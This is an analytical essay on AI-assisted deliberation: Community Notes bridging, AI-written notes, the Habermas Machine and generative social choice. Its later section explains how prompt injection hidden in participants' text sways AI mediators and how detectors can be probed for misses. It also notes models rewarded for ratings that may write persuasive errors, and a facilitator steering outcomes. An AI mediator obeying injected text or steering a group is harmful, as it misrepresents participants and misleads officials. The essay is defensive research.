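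Truong and colleagues studied suppression on a larger scale by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters were "bad," meaning they marked down notes they recognized as helpful. When bad raters coordinated against notes with one political slant, suppression began once they made up about 5 percent of all raters. At about 20 percent, the algorithm displayed none of the helpful notes on the targeted side, while notes on the other side were unaffected. When bad raters didn't coordinate and marked down helpful notes of every kind, the algorithm stopped displaying any helpful notes once they made up only about 12 percent of raters.

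X tries to prevent this by discarding raters who too often disagree with the final result. In the simulation, the filter worked well against a few bad raters. But once there were enough of them to change the results, their ratings matched those results, and the filter no longer caught them.

The attackers' different goals help explain why these percentages amount to far more accounts than Selvam and colleagues' handful. Silencing one side across all of X might take five percent of its raters, or more than 57,000 accounts. Someone trying to influence a single note on a single day needs far fewer, as would someone targeting one statement in a county consultation. Simulated raters are also simpler than real ones. Even when all of them were honest, the algorithm failed to display at least 30 percent of the helpful notes, and over 80 percent when raters varied a lot in generosity.

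### Notes written by AI and rated by people

False posts spread while people research and write notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. They argued that trust in a note depends on who evaluates it rather than who drafts it. The same reasoning would let an AI mediator write a group statement as long as the participants ratify it. Li, De and colleagues also warned that a model trained to win high ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or settle into an "optimally inoffensive" style. Raters might not keep up with the volume, and human writers might lose interest.

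X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. New AI writers must pass automated checks on 50 trial notes, and X then sets each writer's daily submission limit according to how well people rate its notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that the number of notes displayed each day has since risen by 86 percent. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those displayed.

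Raters have kept up so far because notes from X's writer received only 22 percent of their ratings. The writer skips posts where a note is unlikely to succeed and withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after three ratings. This saves effort but gives the first raters a lot of power.

Outside researchers also find that AI notes do well. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, reports that X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes, but the AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes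 scored slightly higher.

The advantage varied with raters' politics, which matters because the system relies on agreement between opponents. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

All of these results measure whether raters like the notes, not whether the notes are true. X's writer learns from past ratings and drops drafts it predicts people will reject, so its notes should rate well whether or not they are true. Settling the worry about persuasive errors would require checking a sample of displayed notes against the facts.

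People haven't obviously stopped writing notes. R Street Institute found that they wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 a month throughout the period it studied. But 42 percent of the posts with a displayed note in June 2026 had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need to write an alternative. Some may instead have been too late, because when X's AI writer and another writer both wrote a note, the AI's usually came first.

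Note writing has also become concentrated. Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of visible notes in an early count. Indicator reported that by May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that people clearly value these notes. X's own AI writer follows the same rules as outside AI writers, and its code is public. Still, X runs the platform and the scoring algorithm and now also drafts most of the notes the public sees, while human raters can only choose among notes already written.

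X has also tried to make drafting more like deliberation by letting an AI revise a note repeatedly in response to people's comments, with poor results. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), only 1.8 percent of these collaborative notes reached display, compared with 14.1 percent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 percent of human ones. This may be because they got too little attention. A note needs about ten ratings to have a chance of being displayed, but the median collaborative note attracted five raters, and most people who rated an early draft didn't return for later ones.

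### Does bridging favor bland statements and the status quo?

Requiring every group to agree favors statements that offend nobody. Suppose Polis finds a group of 900 tenants and a group of 100 landlords, and that 810 tenants and 20 landlords support a cap on rents. That is 83 percent of all participants, but the cap scores only 0.19. A vague call for "fair treatment of everyone in the housing market" that 60 percent of each group supports scores 0.36 and ranks higher. Landlords benefit from the existing rules, so giving them an equal say as a group makes those rules harder to change. The supermajority thresholds that *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes as a protection against fake voters also make existing rules harder to change.

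The arithmetic would be the same if the 100 were a religious minority and the proposal were to close their school, but most people would then welcome the protection. No formula can distinguish a vulnerable minority from a privileged one, so somebody has to make that political judgment. *Computing Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that technologists who present Polis as a way to save democracy are also promoting a particular idea of what democracy is.

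Agreement across groups can still be substantive. In the Taiwanese conversation, supporters and opponents of Uber both wanted its drivers to carry liability insurance, which is specific enough to write into a regulation. Small and colleagues also found that wording mattered a great deal. People who opposed Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve. Such rewording can uncover real agreement, but it can also remove whatever people disagreed about.

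Community Notes' caution leaves some false claims uncorrected. Steve Nowottny, who edits the British fact-checking site Full Fact, told Indicator that the need for consensus may leave the most polarizing political claims without notes. R Street Institute describes a filter that holds back notes when their early support comes mostly from one side, even if most of the ratings are positive. X displayed 5.7 percent of the political notes that people wrote and 15.8 percent of those that AI wrote, so careful wording and sourcing may overcome some of the resistance. Raters praised the AI notes for their neutral tone, which we would also expect if the models had learned to be inoffensive.

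The objection is strongest when bridging decides what the public sees, as it does on X. Polis only ranks statements, and its reports also show which ones divide the groups most. Revel and Pénigaud argue that officials should treat such results as a compass for the community, not as a binding decision. In the housing example, a convener who published only the highest-scoring statements would report that residents want fairness and leave out that 90 percent of tenants want a rent cap.

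## How an AI mediator drafts a group's common position

Bridging can only choose among statements that somebody has already written. If tenants and landlords would both accept a compromise that nobody has proposed, Polis can't find it. An AI mediator can write the compromise, as a human mediator might after talking to each side in private. This gives the software far more control over the wording, so it matters a lot how the software chooses between drafts and whether participants can reject the result.

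### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Google DeepMind named its Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people can reach agreement through open discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with groups of about five people, who never talk to one another:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
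2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model, called the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the drafting and counting to produce several winners.
5. Participants rank these winners themselves, and each person writes a private critique of the statement that comes first.
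6. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 with the critiques added, and participants rank the revised statements.
7. Participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The participants' real votes are a safeguard, because people can vote down a draft that the software wrongly predicted they would like. But they never see a draft that it wrongly predicted they would dislike, so they can't choose it. They also can't reject both final statements, although they do rate how strongly they agree with each one.

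### A simulated election with three people

Suppose Amir, Beth and Carl disagree about the voting age, and the language model has written only three drafts. Draft A lowers the voting age to 16 for all elections, draft B lowers it for local elections only, and draft C keeps it at 18. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | A | B | C |
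| Beth | B | C | A |
| Carl | C | B | A |

Each draft is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a three-way tie. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. Beth and Carl prefer B to A, and Amir and Beth prefer B to C. Draft B wins because it beats each of the others by two votes to one.

In larger groups, these comparisons can go in a circle. Suppose that six of nine people prefer draft A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. The Schulze method scores a chain of preferences by its smallest majority. The chain from A through B to C scores six, which is more than the five people who prefer C to A, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and therefore wins, because six people prefer A to B directly and the chain from B through C to A scores only five.

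The Schulze method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but it doesn't stop someone with two accounts from voting twice.

A single wrong prediction can change the result in a small group. If the reward model had mistakenly put Beth's second choice first, Carl's favorite, draft C, would have beaten both A and B. Carl could also try to cause a mistake by writing that different voting ages for different elections would be the worst outcome. The model might then predict that he prefers A to B. A would then beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, all by two votes to one. If the software broke the tie at random, C would have a one-in-three chance instead of none, but so would the draft Carl likes least. He would also have to guess what the others had written, and the group's real vote might still go against him.

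The reward model can make mistakes even when no one is trying to mislead it. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues compare an inaccurate prediction to a confusing ballot. They warn that the model may misread people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write in standard English. If it does, those people's simulated votes may go to drafts they dislike. As one remedy, they suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct errors.

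### What the experiments found

The 2024 study involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 of them in 75 groups and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent.

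That is a modest lead over amateurs, and it doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional. The machine's statements were also about 20 percent longer, which affected the ratings, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged them clearer and more informative. But the panel saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, and these qualities matter more than clarity for resisting manipulation.

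The process also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share entirely on one side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement didn't change among another 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. The AI may not have caused all of the convergence, because opinions also converged when a group preferred the human mediator's statement. Some of the convergence also came from people moving toward the larger side, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, while the smaller side grew in 20 to 26 percent.

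The researchers then tested versions of the machine with parts removed. According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. So the machine's success depended more on predicting what people would accept than on writing well, and the rule for counting the simulated votes strongly influences the result. The paper notes that designers could adjust this rule to amplify minority views, and a convener with other aims could adjust it too.

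Most of the participants came from an online research platform. To check the findings on a more typical group, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups again increased, and on five of the questions, opinions tended to move in the same direction across groups:

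| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker, and opinions on Brexit did not move at all. The researchers checked whether the AI had caused the shifts by writing statements that leaned toward one side. Groups that saw more statements leaning toward "agree" did not move significantly further in that direction. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a small influence, so the paper's claim that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI" is too strong. Participants also heard from no experts, and the machine can't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up agreeing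 on it.

### Why it can pay to object

To see whose views ended up in the statements, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers. They placed each opinion and each group statement on a line between a clear "yes" and a clear "no", then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statements. In divided groups, the minority made up 29 percent of members on average, and its opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, which gave each minority member nearly 40 percent more influence than each majority member.

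Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so most objections come from the minority, and the revision responds to them. This protects minorities, much as bridging does, but it also rewards people for objecting. Someone who is fairly happy with the first statement could gain by attacking it, while someone who honestly approves of it may end up with a revision they like less. If participants realized this, both sides would exaggerate their objections, and the critiques would no longer show what people think.

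The vote after the revision limits how much one person can sway the result, because a statement that favors one person too much should lose. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time, so the extra weight given to the minority did not usually put off the majority. But these figures are averages for people who had no particular reason to exaggerate, so they don't show how much a determined objector could gain.

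### From five people to a thousand

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of at most five. Nobody could easily check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions was faithful to them. They also worry that seeking agreement in a large group would produce short, bland statements. They propose working in stages. A thousand residents would split into 100 tables of ten, and the machine would draft a common statement for each table. It would then combine the statements from ten tables at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Anyone could compare the statements at one stage with those at the next.

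Working in stages can let a minority win, as in elections with districts. If each stage simply followed the majority, a position could win with as few as 216 supporters out of 1,000, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The risk should be lower in practice because the machine is meant to find compromise instead of following a bare majority. A convener should still assign people to tables at random, so that a bloc can't place its members where they would have the most influence.

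### Several statements instead of one

A single statement can hide disagreements that officials need to know about. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process that instead returns a short list of statements, which may contradict one another. The process guarantees representation to every large enough group that agrees on something.

Suppose a list of *k* statements is divided among *n* people, with each statement assigned to an equal share of *n*/*k* people. The list fails if a group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate the same possible statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. Otherwise, the list satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. The rule covers every statement anyone could write, not just those that participants submitted.

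To represent 100 people with five statements, a language model first writes the statement that would best satisfy some group of 20, measured by how satisfied the group's least satisfied member would be. That statement is assigned to those 20 people, who then leave the pool. The model then does the same for the remaining 80, and so on until there are five statements.

The proof concerns the first person to leave the pool from any group of 20 who would all rate some statement "excellent". Until that person leaves, all 20 are in the pool, so the model could write that statement for them. If it writes a different one, the new statement must satisfy its own 20 recipients at least as well. The first person to leave therefore gets a statement they consider excellent. The proof doesn't cover the other 19, so it guarantees only that at least one of the 20 will get such a statement.

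The argument assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts exactly how each person would rate it. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 US residents who had answered questions about abortion policy and rated five sample statements on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, predicted each rating from the person's other answers and was off by 0.93 points on average. When a person had rated two statements differently, the model put them in the wrong order about one time in eight. GPT-4o had far more information about each person than the Habermas Machine, which uses a short paragraph. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, and the guarantee becomes more useful as the predictions improve.

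The process worked well despite these errors. Fish and colleagues showed the five resulting statements to another 100 people and matched each statement to 20 of them. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the predictions get worse. Prediction errors increase both the size a group must reach for the guarantee to cover it and how much better an alternative statement must be for the group to have a valid complaint. For instance, a group that would need 20 members with perfect predictions might need 30 with imperfect ones.

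They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that each view gets space in proportion to its support. Suppose nine people in a group of ten hold one opinion and the other person holds the opposite. A list that gave each side one statement of the same length would include everybody's view but make the two sides look evenly matched. Under the new rule, nine-tenths of the words must go to the majority's view.

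Under this approach, a bloc of 20 among the 100 participants can secure one of the five statements, but it can't block the other 80 people's statements, as a small bloc sometimes can in Polis. If the 20 are fake accounts, though, officials will read that a fifth of participants hold a view that may belong to one person.

The definition of representation also matters. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that under justified representation, an older and weaker rule, two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the requirement for a list of seven. Whoever runs the process could then fill the other five places freely. The balanced version prevents this but may produce a repetitive list. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes an alternative rule that chooses the list giving as many people as possible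 at least one idea they approve of. Under that rule, a bloc gains little by adding members once the list includes an idea it likes, but officials couldn't tell from the list how many people support each idea.

Other researchers still aim for a single statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats the choice of each word, or part of a word, as a group decision, so that the model takes fairness to participants into account as it writes.

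### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The most demanding real-world use of these methods took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) ran it with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organizations, and describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. Around 100 people first took part in separate online dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 people then joined a shared dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

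Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. Software picked out answers with support on all sides, partly with the Community Notes algorithm. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then combined these into a small number of clear statements, keeping the participants' own words where possible. This took a few hours, whereas negotiators can spend months on such a text. Native speakers checked the wording, and Israeli and Palestinian representatives jointly reviewed the questions, the statements and the results. Finally, all participants voted on every statement, with no AI involved in the count.

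This last vote is a full ratification, because people could reject any of the statements. Each of five demands to world leaders won at least 90 percent support from every side, and all sides ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region won at least 84 percent. The least popular was not a bland demand, since it called for an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion.

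Konya and colleagues scored each statement by its support in the least favorable of the three groups, so no side could outvote another by sending more people. But this scoring gives a veto to each side and to anyone who manages to pack the smallest group. The joint reviews protected against one side, or the mostly American and British technical team, slanting the questions or the wording.

The participants already worked for peace, so their agreement says little about what Israelis and Palestinians in general would accept. Konya and colleagues stress this, and they call the project a case study because they couldn't run a controlled experiment. They also published only some of the results and no figures for individual sides, to avoid giving anyone material to stir up division. The precaution was sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how the process treated each side.

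They also say that one of the project's most useful steps came from a conversation between people. The Israeli Jewish group had said that justifying the October 7 attack would cross a red line. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians discussed this, some feared that the red line would also rule out explaining why the attack happened. The group agreed that explaining an event is different from calling it morally right, and later discussions relied on that distinction.

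### Trust in an apparently neutral machine

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg question whether people's approval of the Habermas Machine shows that it mediated well. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was more objective than it is. People told that an algorithm wrote a statement may not realize that the system's designers chose how to train the models and count the rankings, and that other choices could have produced a different statement.

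The experimenters told participants that an algorithm generated the statements. This could have raised or lowered the ratings, since many people distrust algorithms, as Tessler and colleagues point out. Researchers could settle the question by showing participants identical statements and telling some that a person wrote them and others that an AI did.

One experiment strengthens the objection. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues asked groups to divide real money among charities, with or without an AI facilitator in the discussion. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely without it. But it changed which charities received money, through steps as simple as summarizing the discussion.

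Participants strongly preferred having the facilitator, mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal than before. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator influenced the outcome. This suggests that a convener can't rely on participants to notice when an AI is steering them, even if nobody intended it to.

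### Is agreement the right goal?

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects to the whole conception of deliberation behind the machine. It argues that the design places too much weight on agreement, keeps participants apart, and reduces their role to writing opinions and rating statements. Naming the machine after Habermas is also open to dispute, because *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never said people should deliberate in order to reach consensus.

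Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think it describes the discussion fairly. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The machine selects statements by predicted agreement, so, like bridging, it can favor a vague compromise over an accurate description of a conflict. Whether this matters depends on what the statement is for. People negotiating a contract or a joint letter need a text they can all sign, but an official deciding on a rent cap would find a list of conflicting statements more useful.

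Palomo Hernández also complains that an AI set the agenda, because the researchers used a language model to write the questions and then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, since the removed questions may have been the hardest to agree on, but the machine itself can work on any question a convener chooses. Palomo Hernández further argues that the research helps Google by making AI look beneficial and weakening demands for regulation. That is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the experiments, and DeepMind has published the questions and participants' responses to make this easier.

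A harder criticism to answer is that participants never meet. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people learn to respect one another by facing disagreement directly, and that the 2024 study never measured whether its participants did. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may lose some trust and empathy. But people may also speak more honestly when nobody else in the group can judge them.

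AI can also help people prepare for a conversation instead of replacing it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants first talked through their own views with a chatbot instructed not to steer them. Their groups then had better discussions, as measured by a standard index of how well people justify their claims and respond to others. The improvement was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations, and was largest in groups that disagreed. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for people on the other side.

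This design avoids the problem of a machine writing the group's position, but the AI talks privately with every participant beforehand. A convener who wanted a particular result could change the chatbot's instructions, and participants would have no way to compare what it had told each of them. *Consensus or Diversity?* tests another role, in which an AI argues for views missing from the group. A convener could also influence that result by choosing which views count as missing.

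### Participants who want to win

None of these experiments included people who were trying to cheat. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative approaches in general tend to ignore how organized factions compete for power in politics. Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. Their participants had little reason to do otherwise, because the researchers paid them for their time and the statements had no effect on policy. The peacebuilders had a great deal at stake, but they had come to find common ground.

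A county using such a machine to decide on a casino license couldn't assume that participants would act in good faith. In a group of five, one dishonest participant has 20% of the votes and two have 40%. Dishonest participants could misstate their opinions, exaggerate their critiques or hide instructions to the language model in what they write. To measure the damage, researchers could repeat the 2024 experiment but secretly give one person in each group a position to promote and a bonus for moving the statement toward it. They could then compare the results with those of honest groups.

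## Attacks hidden in what participants write

A participant can try to sway the outcome through prompt injection, which means including text in a contribution that a language model treats as an instruction instead of an opinion. For example, they might tell the mediator to leave out everyone else's views. A convener can protect the mediator's code and settings with passwords, but can't keep participants' words away from it, because the purpose of the exercise is to collect them.

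### Why a mediator can take an opinion for an order

A language model receives the convener's instructions and the participants' opinions as one continuous text. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing in that text marks which part comes from the developer. Developers can put labels around each opinion and train models to distrust commands inside them, but the model still has to judge from the wording what to summarize and what to obey. Political opinions make this harder because so many are worded as commands, such as a resident's comment that the council must scrap a plan and stop listening to property developers.

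Some attacks are also invisible to people. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, described a US court filing with hidden instructions for any AI model that read it to favor the writer. A Connecticut court sanctioned the litigant, according to LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026). Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, had earlier warned that a judge can't see white text on a white background but software that summarizes the filing can read it, according to Techdirt. When lawyers tried such tricks on AI models, only some models pointed them out. A consultation that accepts uploaded documents has the same weakness. A plain text box prevents hidden text, but that doesn't help much if the staff never read the comments.

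Models are especially likely to go along with a request that looks like part of the job. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that only software could read. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. A message asking a mediator to give one argument more weight would look similarly harmless, because weighing arguments is part of a mediator's job.

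### How often one message changes the statement

*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real opinions from the Habermas Machine experiment. The February 2026 revision used 62 yes-or-no policy questions and groups of three to six opinions. A classifier scored each opinion as 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement or 0 if it was ambiguous. A group's net position is the average of these scores. A group with one opinion in favor, three against and one ambiguous has a net position of (1 − 3)/5, or −0.4.

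The researchers then replaced one opinion with an attack and had a language model write the group statement with and without the attack. They used three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B. They measured how often the statement kept its direction (agreement, disagreement or ambiguity), leaving out cases where the model misjudged the group even without an attack.

All the attacks were in readable English. Some told the model to abandon its task, while others falsely said the task was finished and set a new one. The attacks came in five styles: emotional appeals, false claims of expert support, invented statistics, direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible.

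Evenly split groups were the easiest to tip. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis, gives figures from a larger version of the test, with seven small models and 35,521 pairs of statements:

| Statement without an attack | Agrees after an attack in favor | Disagrees after an attack against |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79% | 49% |
| Clearly on the other side | 58% | 35% |

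Some of these shifts may be fair. If a group is split two to two and a message in favor replaces an opinion against, the mediator reads three opinions in favor and one against, so it can reasonably write a statement that leans toward agreement. The measure can't distinguish a fair shift like this from one where the mediator obeyed a command. The second row is stronger evidence, because one changed opinion out of five seldom justifies turning a clear no into a yes.

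Commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotion, false authority or invented statistics, although results varied a lot within each style. The thesis attributes this to models confusing participants' text with the convener's directions. That explanation is more convincing than Gudiño and colleagues' conclusion that rational-sounding arguments work best, because a command contains little reasoning. If the thesis is right, teaching a mediator to resist emotional language wouldn't solve the problem.

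Statements on education and environmental policy were easier to change than those on taxation, public spending or infrastructure. To see who would benefit, the researchers matched the questions to the parties' 2024 manifestos. Attacks that pushed statements toward the positions of the Conservatives and Reform UK tended to succeed more often than those that helped the Greens, Scottish and Welsh nationalists or Irish republicans. This could reflect a bias in the models or the particular questions sampled, and 62 questions are too few to tell which.

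The experiment tested only the drafting step, with a single draft. In the full Habermas Machine, participants also vote, and an attack on the reward model should affect only the attacker's own simulated ballot. But the model that writes the drafts reads all the opinions together. If one message slants all 16 drafts, there is no unslanted draft to choose in either the simulated election or the real vote.

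### What each layer of defense adds

Gudiño and colleagues tried to protect the mediator in three ways. They first ran every text through a detector, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, and replaced anything it flagged with a note that the opinion had been deleted. The detector flagged 99.31 percent of the attacks and none of the genuine opinions. Next, they reduced each remaining opinion to a label for its direction and a few bullet points, so that the mediator never saw the participant's wording. Finally, they retrained the mediator, rewarding it for listing each person's position and counting the positions before writing the statement.

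The thesis reports how often the statement had the wrong direction after each step, using Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defense | Statements with the wrong direction |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and restatement | 41.6% |
| Detector, restatement and retraining | 20.2% |

The detector catches nearly every attack, yet almost half the statements are still wrong. Very little attack text can have reached the mediator, so most of the remaining errors probably arose because the model lost track of who held which opinion once one was missing. Another of Gudiño-Rosero's tests supports this. Giving the model a calculator to count positions, instead of retraining it, cut the error rate to 29.6 percent, so much of the improvement seems to come from better counting rather than better resistance to attacks.

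Better counting makes the mediator follow the majority. This is a drawback because the Habermas Machine is supposed to find wording that both sides can accept, and a good compromise may be neither a yes nor a no. A convener who only wants to know which side is larger could hold a vote without a language model.

The full defense also has trouble with ambiguity. In the February version, even without an attack, it often turned a divided group's ambiguous statement into a clear yes or no, so an official would read that a divided town had made up its mind. In the thesis, ambiguous statements stayed ambiguous more often, but more than a quarter of the statements that should have opposed a policy became ambiguous under attack. The defense also changed the direction of about 15 percent of statements without an attack.

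The detector's score is also less reassuring than it looks. The researchers wrote only 40 attack texts and inserted different policies into them, so the test had little variety. Even at 99.31 percent, about seven in 1,000 attacks would get through. An attacker could find one of these by testing messages at home against a public detector, then submit only that one. Gudiño-Rosero argues that this problem affects every published detector, however accurate. The study also left out attacks that look like computer code, and an attack could manipulate the model that restates opinions.

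Gudiño and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by drafting statements for small local groups and then merging them. An attack would then reach only one group's draft, and the people in that group could notice it. But a successful attack could copy its instruction into the local statement, which the mediator would read at the next stage, so participants would have to check the local statements before the software merged them.

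### Do the strongest models resist?

All seven models in the thesis are small, and stronger models do better, at least in tests of AI agents that read emails or websites and then take actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant.

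A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 200 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. The contestants could see the agent's response and adjust their attack, whereas a participant in a consultation may see only the final statement. But the participant could practice on the same model if the convener has disclosed which one it uses.

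Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection test. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 later did better, with attackers succeeding 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6 percent for Mythos 5 and 5.5 percent for the older Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) also found no successes in 140 multi-step trials against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But those trials used attacks written in advance, and attackers who adapt may succeed.

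The results for small models therefore probably overstate how often a crude command would work on a mediator built on one of today's best models. They are weaker evidence about subtle attacks. In the competition, the attacker always wanted something the user clearly didn't, such as hiding an urgent email. An attack on a group statement may only need to change its emphasis, and none of these tests measured that. Some conveners will also keep using small models because they are cheaper and can run on a government's own computers.

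### Lying without giving the software any orders

A participant can also mislead a mediator with an ordinary but insincere opinion, which contains nothing for a detector to find. Tessler and colleagues warn that people who use the Habermas Machine repeatedly might learn to manipulate it, even if nobody fully understands how it works. They want researchers to attack the system to find out which kinds of lies work.

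Exaggeration has the most effect when software adds up how strongly people say they feel. Suppose five people score two drafts. Four prefer draft A by one point each, and the fifth prefers draft B but claims a difference of ten points. B wins on total score. If they rank the drafts instead, A wins by four votes to one, however strongly the fifth person claims to feel.

A predecessor of the Habermas Machine was tested with several rules for combining predicted scores, including one that used only the score of the least satisfied participant. That rule protects people who would otherwise lose badly, but it lets whoever complains most convincingly decide the result. Rankings avoid this but ignore how much each person has at stake, so someone who would lose their home to a new road has the same influence as someone who mildly dislikes the noise.

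### Why no voting rule is completely safe

People who rank drafts can still lie about which ones they prefer. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voter can in some situations get a better result by lying under any voting rule that always gives the same result for the same ballots, allows each of at least three options to win, and doesn't simply follow one person's ballot. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) summarize the theorem in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*.

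The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, is no exception. Suppose seven people have these honest rankings of three drafts:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 1 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |

Draft A wins because it beats both B and C by four votes to three. If the two people in the last row pretend that A is their last choice, C beats A by five to two, while B still beats C by five to two and A still beats B by four to three. The chain from B through C to A has a strength of five, more than A's four direct votes against B, so B wins, as the two people wanted.

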